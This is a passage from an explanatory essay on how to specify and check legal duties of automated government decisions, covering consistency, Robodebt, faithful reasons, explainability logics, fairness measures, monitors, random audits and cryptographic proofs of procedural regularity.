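Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others. According to an old objection, "treat like cases alike" therefore requires nothing until someone specifies which similarities matter, and is superfluous afterward, because the rule that specifies them already settles each case. Binns makes the related point that most machine-learning models always give the same output for the same input, so even bad ones automatically satisfy one kind of consistency.

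The objection succeeds against a specification that only says "similar cases". It is less convincing against the four requirements here, which need different amounts of help:

| Requirement | What someone must supply | A bad system that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Same record, same decision | what belongs to the record | stops the benefit if the recorded income is an odd number |
| Similar records, similar decisions | a distance between people | stops everyone's benefit |
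| No effect from listed facts | the list | uses postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity |
| Agreement with earlier decisions | the factors and the side each one favours | repeats an early mistake |

Two runs on the same file are alike in every respect, so the program that gives conflicting decisions in 18% of such pairs is inconsistent no matter which similarities are relevant. Horty's test requires a list of factors but doesn't require anyone to weigh them in advance, and an agency that decides Cases E and F differently still fails it.

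Consistency still matters once there is a rule. Two panels can apply the same rule about households and still disagree, as in the earlier example of 200 cases, which gives a tenant who lost before one panel reason to ask for a second look. The systems in the table's last column pose a more serious problem than emptiness, because they are all consistent in the required sense but unacceptable.

### Robodebt

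Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, applied an unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The overview of the royal commission's findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains how it worked. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The scheme compared the income she had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. If she did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the reported income evenly over the period and raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high.

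Suppose a student earned 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income during that time. Averaging spreads her 13,000 over 26 fortnights, so the software calculates that she earned 500 in every fortnight on benefit and owes money back. Such cases were common. Professor Whiteford's analysis for the commission, described in ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income.

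Barring software faults, the scheme could have passed several tests of consistency. The same data produced the same debt, and the averaging formula did not use anyone's sex or ethnicity. A proof that the agency had used one rule for everyone would not have helped the student, because the scheme treated people alike if they had the same average income, whereas the law treated them alike if they had the same income in a given fortnight. In the second half of the year, neither the student nor someone who had been out of work all year earned anything, so the law entitled both to the same benefit, but only the student got a debt. A consistency check that compared people by fortnightly income, as the statute did, would have exposed the error, but the tax office's data did not contain fortnightly figures.

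Government lawyers also warned officials in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, according to the overview in the Tasmanian Times. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme's business rules and concluded that they accurately captured the legal requirements. By the end of January 2017, 99,404 people already had debts based on averaging.

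When some people appealed, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside their debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department recalculated those debts from other evidence but kept averaging everyone else's income. This failed the requirement to agree with earlier decisions, at least in the ordinary sense. The statute only required the government to have "due regard" to the tribunal's rulings, so a specifier would have to decide whether the rulings count as binding. Other people with the same kind of debt would also have struggled to cite the rulings, because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions.

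The government gave in after a court case in 2019. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, as reported in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, including that agencies make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions on social security. Independent experts could then compare the rules with the statute, and claimants could find out that someone else had already won the same argument.

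## Specifying that reasons are given

A claimant who suspects that someone else has already won her argument first needs to know why her own claim failed. In Case D the agency stopped a benefit on the same kind of evidence that had saved the tenant's in Case A, and it sent its reasons on day 15. The log therefore satisfies the obvious rule:

> always (decision → within 5 days reasons)

But the log entry shows only that a letter went out. A letter that said "Your benefit has stopped because you are not entitled to it" would satisfy the rule as well as a full account would. The duty to give reasons includes several requirements, and a specifier should write each one separately because an agency can meet some and fail others.

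| Demand | A letter that fails it |
|---|---|
| It contains a reason | repeats the decision in other words |
| The agency fixed the reason when it decided | gives a ground that the officer wrote down only after the tenant appealed |
| The reason is faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the decision | cites the payslips, although the program never used them |
| The tenant can understand it | lists the program's 400 numerical weights |
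| It justifies the decision in law | truthfully gives the tenant's surname as the ground |

### Reasons fixed when the agency decides

The best-known American rule on timing comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's decision on a ground that the agency had not relied on when it decided. The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had to approve the plan, would not let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company as other holders could. It relied on rules that courts had developed for trustees and others who manage property on someone's behalf, but the Court held that those rules did not support the order. The Commission also defended the order by pointing to its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court rejected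 that defence because the Commission had not relied on that experience when it made the order.

For the housing agency, the rule becomes:

> always (the agency defends a decision on ground g → once before (decision on ground g))

A program can check this if the log records each ground with a date and nobody can alter old entries. An agency can comply in form but not in substance by listing every ground it might ever need in every letter, such as "income, household, residence or other circumstances". It can also decide again on a new ground. The Commission did so, reached the same result on the basis of its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947. The rule still has some value to the person affected, because officials with the power to decide must consider the new ground themselves, and she may get a chance to answer it before they decide.

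When software makes a decision, it is harder to tell whether a later explanation gives the original reason or a new one. Suppose the program records only its decision, and a second program works out an explanation when the tenant appeals on day 40. If the agency has kept the record and the exact version of the software, a rerun can show what the decision depended on at the time. If the agency reruns the case on updated software, the explanation describes a program that did not decide her case. An agency that wants to explain decisions on request should therefore archive the software version with each decision, along with any random numbers the software used.

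### Reasons that match the decision

Suppose the letter in Case D gives as its reason that the payslips do not show when the job ended. A tester can add an end date to the payslips and run the software again. If the benefit still stops, the missing date did not determine the decision. As a formula:

> For every trace x whose letter gives fact g as the reason for "stop", and every trace y whose record differs from x's only by a favourable change to g, y ends in "continue".

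This is too strict when a decision has two sufficient grounds. If a tenant earns too much and has also left the city, correcting either fact alone will not save her benefit, so the formula would reject a truthful letter that gives both. A better test changes all the stated facts together, which should reverse the decision. It then leaves each fact unchanged in turn. If the decision still reverses without a change to the tenant's address, the agency had no need to cite the address. Finkbeiner and Siber write a condition of this kind for two facts, under which changing both would reverse the outcome and changing only one would not. (When a language model writes out its reasoning, comparing the text with what determined the answer needs tests of its own.)

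European Union law requires faithful reasons for certain automated decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires. The court responsible for enforcing this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

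In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Sending only the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

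The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works. But a firm that describes how different data would have changed the decision can still choose which data to mention. Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. She would have passed with a higher income, with a longer stay at her address, or without a late payment in 2021. The firm could truthfully mention only her income, even though the late payment is an error that she could prove. A specifier could prevent this by requiring the firm to report every fact whose correction would reverse the decision.

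The ruling also requires a firm that believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

### When a rejected applicant knows why

Finkbeiner and Siber ask whether a system gives people enough information to know why it decided as it did, whether or not that information comes in a letter. Their main formula concerns the toy hiring system in which an applicant gets an offer if her job and gender match the recruiter's preference. In words:

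> always (no offer → for some attributes α and β: the applicant knows that, with α and β, she might have got an offer)

The attributes α and β are the applicant's own, such as the job she applies for. "Might have got an offer" is a counterfactual in the sense of the philosopher David Lewis. It is true if she gets an offer in at least one of the closest traces, meaning those in which she has α and β and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual trace. One trace is closer than another if its differences from the actual trace are a proper subset of the other's. "Knows" means, as before, that the statement is true in every trace she cannot tell apart from the actual one.

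With three jobs and two genders, the recruiter can have six preferences. Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT when the recruiter wants a woman for sales. In the explainable version of the system, she sees this preference after her rejection. Every trace she cannot rule out contains the same preference, and in each one she would have received an offer if she had applied for sales, so the formula is true. In the unexplainable version, she learns only that the recruiter did not want a woman for IT. Five preferences remain possible, and each alternative application would have succeeded under just one of them. She knows she should have done something different, but not what, so the formula is false.

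Explainability is a hyperproperty because one trace is not enough to judge whether the applicant knows why she failed. We also need the other traces that she cannot rule out and the traces closest to each of those.

A system can satisfy such a requirement without sending any explanation. In rock paper scissors, a player who learns only that she lost can work out her opponent's move and what would have beaten it. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) also examines a variant with a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock no longer knows whether she faced paper, which scissors would have beaten, or the well, which only paper beats. Similarly, a letter from a benefits office saying "You are not entitled" may be enough if there is only one possible ground for stopping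 the benefit and the tenant knows the figures. If a second ground leads to the same letter, she can no longer tell which one applied.

The word "might" weakens Finkbeiner and Siber's formula when decisions involve chance. The program that ignores every letter and continues 30% of benefits at random would pass a version written for tenants, because any tenant who lost could know that her benefit might have continued with a different letter, if only by luck. Finkbeiner and colleagues include chance in the explanation by treating it as an extra participant who tosses coins. They can then require the system to tell people how the coins fell.

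The knowledge operator does not capture whether the tenant can understand the explanation, just as it does not capture whether she can read the language of a notice. An agency could therefore satisfy the formula by publishing its entire source code and sending each tenant her record, even though the Court of Justice rejected the bare algorithm as neither concise nor intelligible. To check whether a letter is understandable, the agency has to test it on people, for example by showing it to a sample of tenants and asking what evidence would change the decision. If 80% of native speakers answered correctly but only 30% of other tenants did, the agency would have to rewrite or translate the letter. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, call the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness" and write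 that no existing metric measures it.

### Explained but unlawful

In the hiring system, the recruiter selects partly by gender. If the recruiter wants a man for IT and a woman applies, the explainable version tells her this. She then knows that she might have got an offer if she were a man, which makes the formula true. The explanation is faithful and easy to understand, and in most legal systems it would be evidence of unlawful discrimination. It helps her bring a claim, but it does not justify the rejection.

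Finkbeiner and Siber show how to exclude such explanations by ignoring every counterfactual trace in which the applicant's gender differs from her actual gender. No remaining change would have brought an offer to the woman who applied for IT, so the system fails the requirement.

Their reason for the exclusion, however, is that an applicant cannot act on an explanation about her gender. Whether an applicant can act on a criterion does not determine whether the criterion is lawful. An employer who rejects union members could satisfy the restricted formula, because an applicant can leave her union. A lender who rightly refuses a 17-year-old would fail it, because the applicant cannot make herself older. A specifier who wants to exclude unlawful grounds needs a list of them from the law, and that list will not match the facts people cannot change.

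### Explanations that reveal other people's data

Finkbeiner and Siber proved that checking such requirements is decidable for systems with finitely many states, meaning that an algorithm can take any such system and any formula in their logic and always finish with the right answer. In the worst case, the computation needed grows as a tower of exponents (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), which gets taller with each "knows" or counterfactual nested inside another. Their explainability formulas contain only a few such layers. The requirement of finitely many states is a more practical obstacle, because tenants can write anything in a letter. Somebody would first have to reduce the letters to a few types.

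The later paper with Frenkel includes a working checker and a slightly different requirement. Both papers use the abbreviation ICE, but it stands for Internal Counterfactual Explainability in the paper by Finkbeiner and Siber and for Internal Causal Explainability in the paper with Frenkel. In the causal version, it is not enough to know one change that might have helped. The person must know exactly how the outcome depended on her own actions:

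> always (outcome → for some cause X among the person's own actions: she knows that X caused the outcome)

The main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls step by step until someone bids. Say that the price falls from 100 to 90 to 80. Bidder 2 bids at 90, while Bidder 1 waits for 80 and loses. Bidder 1 would have won by bidding at 100, and might have won a tie at 90. Finkbeiner and colleagues compare three versions of this auction:

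| Version | What Bidder 1 sees besides her own bids and result | Does she know how her bids caused the loss? | Do Bidder 2's bids stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | when the auction opens and closes | no | yes |
| Public | every bid | yes | no |
| Explained | a signal when the first bid arrives | yes | only with three or more bidders |

In the blind version, Bidder 1 cannot rule out that someone bid at 100, which would have made a bid at 90 too late. From the signal, she learns when the winning bid was made but not who made it. With only two bidders, though, a bidder who hears the signal and has not bid knows that the other one did, so that auction cannot be both explained and private.

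The privacy requirement here is quite weak:

> always (not (Bidder 1 knows that Bidder 2 is bidding))

With three bidders, Bidder 1 may be able to narrow down who placed the first bid to two people, and the formula allows this because she is not certain which of them it was. It also lets her infer from the absence of a signal that Bidder 2 has not bid yet. An agency that holds medical records or income data would want a stricter rule.

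The same conflict arises when people ask why somebody else was more successful. The tenant in Case D may want to know why the tenant in Case A kept her benefit, and a full answer could require the agency to disclose a stranger's payslips. An explanation can also reveal information about other people without mentioning them. In an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, an employer tells a rejected applicant that the pay she asked for was above its limit. If she then sees a very similar applicant get the job, she can infer something about that person's salary. The Court of Justice's procedure would let an authority or court examine such protected data, but the person asking might still not learn the whole explanation.

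The checker took less than a second to check the causal requirement with two bidders and about eight seconds with five. Its largest test was a coin-matching game for 12 players with 4,096 transitions. A case file with 12 yes-or-no facts has 4,096 possible combinations, and one with 30 has over a billion. At the sizes tested, an agency could check a simplified model of its rules and standard letters, but probably not all of its software.

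### Explaining software and justifying a decision

Many European legal systems call the duty to give reasons "motivation". *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes motivation, which justifies a particular decision by its facts and legal grounds, from explanation, which describes how a program works.

Their example is an EU rule that allows lorry drivers to drive for nine hours a day, or up to ten hours on no more than two days a week. Guintchev and colleagues found that when a driving day starts on Sunday and ends on Monday, it can count towards either week. Suppose a driver has two days of nine and a half hours in one week, then an overnight shift of the same length from Sunday to Monday, and another day of that length later in the second week. If the software assigns the overnight shift to the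 first week, she has three long days in that week and has broken the rule. If it assigns the shift to the second week, she has two long days in each week and has complied.

The authority can explain precisely how its software counted the hours. To justify a fine, it must also explain why the shift legally belongs to the first week, and the programmer may have chosen that week without considering the question. Conversely, an official who does not know how the software works can write a legally sound justification from the wording of the rule, but the letter will not reflect how the software reached the decision. *Chenery* rules this out, since the decision must be justified by the ground on which the agency acted.

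Part of the duty to justify is open to a formal check:

> always (decision d → the reasons cite a rule in force and facts on the record from which d follows)

A program can confirm that an income of 2,400 is above a limit of 2,000, but it can confirm that a shared kitchen and a joint bank account make two people a household only if someone has already defined "household". "In force" also needs a careful definition, because a Robodebt letter that cited the averaging rule would pass a check against the agency's business rules but fail a check against the statute.

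Guintchev and colleagues examined whether it would help to write the law itself in a formal language. They translated the driving rule into Gallina, in which people can prove that software matches its specification, and compared the two versions under four further legal principles.

| Principle | Rule in ordinary language | Rule in formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act within the law | fits existing practice, but can leave programmers to interpret the rule | allows a proof that the software follows the rule, but fits poorly into present law-making |
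| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their actions | familiar to citizens, but open to several readings | has one meaning, which most citizens cannot read |
| No arbitrary decisions | programmers may choose a reading without justifying it | the same input always gives the same result |
| Clarity | easy to read, though the software may stay opaque | hard to read for citizens and officials |

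Guintchev and colleagues do not recommend either language over the other and suggest that lawmakers might combine them. They also argue that a proof of correctness can partly make up for a lack of stated reasons, because it assures the driver that the software works as the authority intended. That seems right, provided the authority's intention was lawful. Their conclusion that software with such a proof is impartial goes too far, since Robodebt's averaging formula also gave the same result for the same data. A formal language moves the choice of interpretation from the programmer to whoever writes the formula. This is an improvement if that person answers to the public, but the choice may still be a bad one. The comparison also covers only conventional programs in areas without official discretion.

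### Different reasons for different groups

A lender might judge men mainly on their credit scores and women mainly on their employment history, yet approve the same share of each group. Each applicant could receive a letter that accurately stated the reasons for the decision, and nobody would notice the difference without comparing letters. Researchers have tried to measure such differences by calculating how much each fact contributed to each decision.

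Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a measure that works as follows:

1. Choose 100 pairs of similar people, with one person from each group in every pair.
2. Calculate the contributions with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the facts it used.
3. Measure how far the two groups' contributions differ.
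4. Shuffle the people between the groups many times, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

The resulting share is the score. A score near 0 means that the model's reasons differ between the two groups, and a score near 1 means that they are similar. Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on seven datasets, with and without a penalty for giving different reasons to similar people. The penalty raised the average score from 0.158 to 0.917 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions also fell, from 0.191 to 0.122.

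Similar reasons did not always lead to similar outcomes. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the score for similar reasons rose to 0.982, but the gap in outcomes grew slightly, from 0.239 to 0.261. Wang and colleagues attribute such remaining gaps to bias in the data. When they trained models to reduce the gap in outcomes directly, the gap shrank, but the score for similar reasons stayed near 0 or fell, because the models offset the bias in the data by favouring the disadvantaged group. Some people would call that a fair correction, so a low score is not enough to show that a model is unjust.

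The score is also easy to misread because it is a p-value, which reflects the strength of the evidence for a difference as well as the size of that difference. A trivial difference could push the score towards 0 if there are thousands of pairs, and a serious one might go unnoticed if there are only ten. An agency that adopted a minimum score would also have to fix the number of pairs.

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, looked for applicants who got the same decision for different reasons. They matched each applicant with a financially similar person from the other group who had the same true outcome in the data, and compared the two sets of contributions on a scale from 0 (the same reasons) to 1 (opposite reasons). The table shows some of their results for German credit data from the 1990s and American mortgage data from 2024. The gap is the difference between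 the groups in the rate of correct approvals or in the rate of mistaken approvals, whichever is larger.

| Data | Model | Gap | Same decision, different reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | fairness method that alters the data | 0.339 | 90.7% |
| German credit | fairness method that adjusts the decision threshold | 0.182 | 91.6% |
| German credit | fairness method that constrains training | 0.212 | 89.9% |
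| German credit | Popoola and Sheppard's method | 0.018 | 17.1% |
| Mortgages | no fairness method | 0.006 | 50.7% |
| Mortgages | Popoola and Sheppard's method | 0.008 | 1.0% |

Popoola and Sheppard present the figures of about 90% as evidence of hidden bias in models with fair outcomes, but those models had gaps of 18 to 34 percentage points, which are hardly fair. The mortgage model is a better example because its gap was under one point, yet it reached half of its decisions by what the measure counts as different reasoning. The paper gives two figures for how much their method improved the average reasoning score on the mortgage data, 0.26 in the text and 0.159 in the table.

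The measure can also give a false positive when a lender applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose only income matters, the average income is 50,000, and two matched applicants earn 50,500 and 49,500. Compared with the average, income counts slightly in favour of the first applicant and slightly against the second. The measure compares only the direction of these contributions, not their size, so the pair scores 1, the worst possible result. Popoola and Sheppard expect close matching to limit such effects, but these two applicants are already almost identical. Some of the 50.7% may therefore be false positives.

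These methods can also fail to reveal a model's real reasons. SHAP feeds a model altered versions of a file, so a model that detects altered files can produce fair results on them and discriminatory results on the real ones. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method that explains a finished model from outside can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

An agency could still use the measures to decide which letters to read. It might pick the 50 matched pairs with the largest differences and have an officer compare the reasons given to the two people in each pair. This takes the officer a few minutes per pair, and if a difference turns out to be real, the agency knows which two cases it can reopen.

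## Choosing how to check each property

How much evidence is needed to check a requirement depends largely on its form. A single case can refute a formula about all cases or prove one that claims only that some case exists. For example, an officer who compares fifty pairs of letters may find two tenants whom the agency treated differently, but the comparison can't show that the agency treated everyone else alike.

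| Requirement | Enough to prove a violation | Enough to prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision to stop | one case file | a proof that covers every possible case |
| Interview within 30 days of a request | one case file, once the 30 days are over | a proof that covers every possible case |
| Same record, same decision | two runs on one record with different decisions | a proof that covers every possible pair |
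| Some submission changes some decision (weak responsiveness) | a search through every file and every submission | one changed decision |
| Everyone who loses had a way to win (strong responsiveness) | one losing file and a search through all its submissions | a winning submission for every possible losing file |
| The stated reasons match the decision | a rerun in which correcting the stated facts changes nothing | reruns for that letter, or a proof for all letters |
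| The tenant knows the ground | a possible case that looks the same to her but has another ground | a check of every case she cannot tell apart from hers |

Most of these requirements are easier to refute than to prove. If a program decides every case consistently unless the tenant was born on 29 February, a tester could run a million pairs of files without finding the fault. Weak responsiveness is easier to prove, because one changed decision is enough, but a tester can refute it only where a program can try every possible submission, as in recourse verification.

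To check the reasons for a decision, a tester has to rerun the system with altered facts. Suppose every tenant in the log who sent undated payslips lost her benefit. The missing dates may have been the reason, but those tenants may also have had higher incomes, and the tester can't tell from the log which one mattered. For a letter that gives three facts as its grounds, the full test takes four runs, one with all the facts changed and one more for each fact.

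### Proofs, model checkers and monitors

Program verification means proving mathematically that software has a given property whatever the input. As Kroll, Huey and colleagues explain in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), such a proof makes tests for that property unnecessary, because they would all pass. Verification requires the source code and specialist work. This work was expensive when they wrote, but they expected the cost to fall sharply.

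Some proofs also need a model of the people the program will assess. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an employer's program that hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone else whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus five. The program never reads an applicant's ethnicity, but in the paper's model, minority applicants come from colleges that rank five places lower on average. Under this model, the program would hire about 9% of minority applicants and 19% of other applicants. The paper's tool can prove or disprove claims about such rates for decision trees and small neural networks, but the result depends on how accurate the population model is. Proving that similar people get similar decisions is much harder, because the tool has to reason about several runs of the program at once.

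A model checker works on a simplified model of the system and searches it exhaustively for a counterexample. For the notice rule, the model has to keep track of only three facts at the start of each day:

- how long ago notice went out (never, 1 to 14 days, or at least 15)
- whether the tenant has replied since then
- whether the benefit has stopped

These facts have 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, so a checker can examine them all instantly. If a programmer had written 14 days instead of 15, the checker would return a case with notice on day 0, no reply and a stop on day 14. The result applies to the real software only if the model matches it.

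A monitor reads each trace as the system produces it and needs no access to the code. For the notice rule, it needs a live log and can hold back a stop letter that would break the rule. Consistency is harder to monitor because, as *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) points out, a monitor may have to compare each case with all the others. For 10,000 cases, that is almost 50 million pairs.

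*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that speed up this search. After each decision, the monitor lists all earlier cases that were similar but ended differently, for a person to examine. Each check took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, even for models with over 350 million parameters, whereas attempts to prove consistency usually fail for networks with more than about 1,000 neurons. The monitors also found considerable violations in models trained to treat similar inputs alike. But a monitor compares only the cases that arise, so a year without an alarm does not prove that the system is consistent.

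Other requirements concern averages, such as the share of benefits that the agency continues. A monitor can calculate the share so far exactly. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) shows that a monitor cannot predict the long-run share without assumptions about how the system may change, because a system that has stopped every benefit so far might continue every benefit from tomorrow. The paper also describes enforcers, which override decisions to keep an average near a target. In a benefits office, an enforcer could stop a tenant's benefit because the previous three tenants had kept theirs, which would break the duty to decide her case only on her record.

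### A random audit of 3,000 decisions

An auditor who cannot see the software can still check a random sample of case files. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 decisions at random and finds that all of them comply with the notice rule. If one decision in a thousand broke the rule, the chance of drawing no violation would be:

> 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

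| Upper bound wanted | Decisions to check, if none is a violation |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

A single violation among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. Even if the sample contains no violations, an agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year could still commit 200 violations a year, so the result is evidence that violations are rare but does not rule them out.

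The bound also applies only to the agency's decisions as a whole. Suppose one tenant in 200 needs notices in another language. The sample would include about 15 such tenants, and 15 clean files are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18% in that group. An auditor worried about a small group should sample it separately.

The calculation is unreliable if the log is incomplete. If 2% of decisions are missing from the log, all of them could be violations, and the true rate could be about 2.1% instead of 0.1%. The log may also omit the relevant events, as Missouri's case files omitted the failed phone calls. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when their study reports none.

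If the agency chooses the sample, the calculation does not apply. An agency that broke the rule in half of 100,000 cases would still have 50,000 files that complied, and could pick all 3,000 from those. The auditor should therefore draw the case numbers, and only after the agency can no longer alter the log.

### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Kroll and colleagues describe cryptographic tools that can fix a record in this way. Their main purpose is to prove procedural regularity, which means that an agency decides every case under one announced rule, fixed in advance. They break this down into four conditions:

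- The agency used the same rule for each decision.
- It specified the rule fully, and recorded it reliably, before it knew whose cases the rule would decide.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

Publishing the source code does not prove that these conditions hold, because the agency might have used a different program. The agency may also have good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Tax cheats would adapt to a published rule for choosing whom to audit, and checking a benefit decision can require a tenant's private data.

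A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope in a public place. The agency computes a short code from its program and a long random number, called the opening key. It publishes the code, for instance in an official gazette, but keeps the program and the key secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the program from the code, or find a different program and key that produce the same code. If a court later obtains the program and the key, it can recompute the code, and a match proves that the agency had this program on the day of publication. The key matters most when the contents are short. Without it, anyone could discover a committed decision by computing the codes for "stop" and "continue" and seeing which one matches the published code.

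An agency could still publish a meaningless code or destroy the key. A court would then know that the agency had misbehaved but not what it was hiding, although Kroll and colleagues note that the court could assume the worst.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Suppose a man who cannot tell red from green holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a friend wants to prove to him that they differ. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the friend says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. A friend who saw no difference would guess right half the time, so the chance of getting all 20 right would be about one in a million. The man becomes convinced without learning which ball is red. Proofs about software also use random checks that a false claim would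 almost certainly fail, but they apply these checks to equations that represent the program's steps.

For each case, the agency publishes three commitments: A to the rule, B to the tenant's data and C to the decision. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C. The tenant, or an expert working for her, can check this without seeing the rule or anyone else's data. If A is the same in every case, the agency used the same rule each time. The agency can also prove some facts about the rule while keeping it secret, such as that it does not use gender. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a similar system for government access to encrypted data, with records that officials cannot back-date.

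Secret rules are harder to defend in a benefits office than in tax enforcement, because a tenant cannot argue against a rule she has never seen. The agency should publish its rule and use these proofs to protect personal data. It should also give each tenant the key to her own data so she can check them, because the proof does not show that the data are true. The proof is still valid if B contains the payroll record of someone else with the same name. If an officer enters "one household", the proof covers only what the program did with that answer.

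Decisions that involve chance need a further safeguard. If the agency draws lots for its ten flats by computer, an official can rerun the program until a particular friend wins. With a hundred families, this takes ten runs on average. Kroll and colleagues recommend calculating all the random numbers from a single starting number, the seed, so that anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw.

Several parties should contribute to the seed so that none of them controls it. Suppose the agency chooses 7, a tenants' association chooses 4, and a public roll of a ten-sided die gives 5. The sum is 16, and its last digit, 6, is the seed. (Real seeds are much longer.) If the agency and the association commit to their numbers before the roll, a fair die makes all ten seeds equally likely, even if the two collude. If the die is loaded, the result is still random as long as one of the other numbers is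 random and independent of the rest. The agency must also fix the order of the families before the roll, or it could move a family it favors into a winning place.

### The diversity visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers about 50,000 green cards a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The State Department groups applicants into six regions, puts each region's applicants in random order and selects people from the top until it reaches the region's limit. It then screens them for eligibility.

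According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, the Department received almost 15 million entries for the 2012 draw and posted the results on 1 May 2011. It cut off access four days later, after about 22,000 winners had seen their results. Over 90% of those selected had applied on the first two days, and the Department declared the lottery invalid.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), which gives the share as 98%, explains how this happened. The Department had replaced a commercial statistics program with a contractor's new program, which contained a coding error. The tests checked only that each region had the right limit and that the total number of winners was correct. A draw can satisfy both without being random, so the testers had checked the wrong properties.

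The redesign that Kroll and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Long before the draw, the Department publishes a commitment to its software.
2. It publishes a commitment to all the applications.
3. It combines a random number from a public ceremony with a number to which it committed earlier and with data that identify each application. Applicants or independent organisations could also contribute numbers.
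4. It runs the lottery and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed data, produced the result.
5. An oversight body checks that the software follows the statute.

Applicants could then verify the draw without learning who else had applied. Winners would benefit too, because some people suspect the US government of choosing its friends, and winners may face reprisals for supposedly having helped it.

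The first four steps would not have prevented the failure in 2011. The Department would have committed to the faulty program and then proved that this program had produced the result. Only the fifth step, or better testing, would have revealed the error. An official could also insert fake entries and, if one won, give its place to a friend. Kroll and colleagues say this is difficult to rule out and suggest borrowing methods from secure electronic voting.

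Procedural regularity covers only the decisions that an agency makes, so the duty to hold the lottery needs its own rule with a deadline. The Department suspended the programme in December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *US Diversity Visa lottery remains suspended as appeals court blocks reopening* (2026). A judge ordered it to reopen registration by 1 November 2026, but an appeals court put the order on hold because the law firm that had sued was probably not among those the statute protects. A would-be applicant then filed a new lawsuit, as Rahman reports in *Green card update* (2026).

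Kroll and colleagues also stress that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. Robodebt's averaging formula could have passed all these checks, and someone would still have had to check whether it was lawful.

### A specification for challenged decisions

In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) propose making that comparison part of every appeal. Each contestable system would have a formal specification of its legal duties. Lawyers and developers would collect the relevant laws, turn them into concrete norms and write these in a formal language, if possible with the regulator's approval. When someone challenges a decision, a person or program would check its record against the specification.

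Their example is Lufthansa's pricing software, which raised prices by up to 30% after a competitor, Air Berlin, went bankrupt. The German competition authority cleared the airline, which had shown that its cheaper seats had sold out and that the price ranges were comparable to those of earlier years. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest two norms based on these points. One is an ordering rule:

> always (dearer seats on sale → once before cheaper seats sold out)

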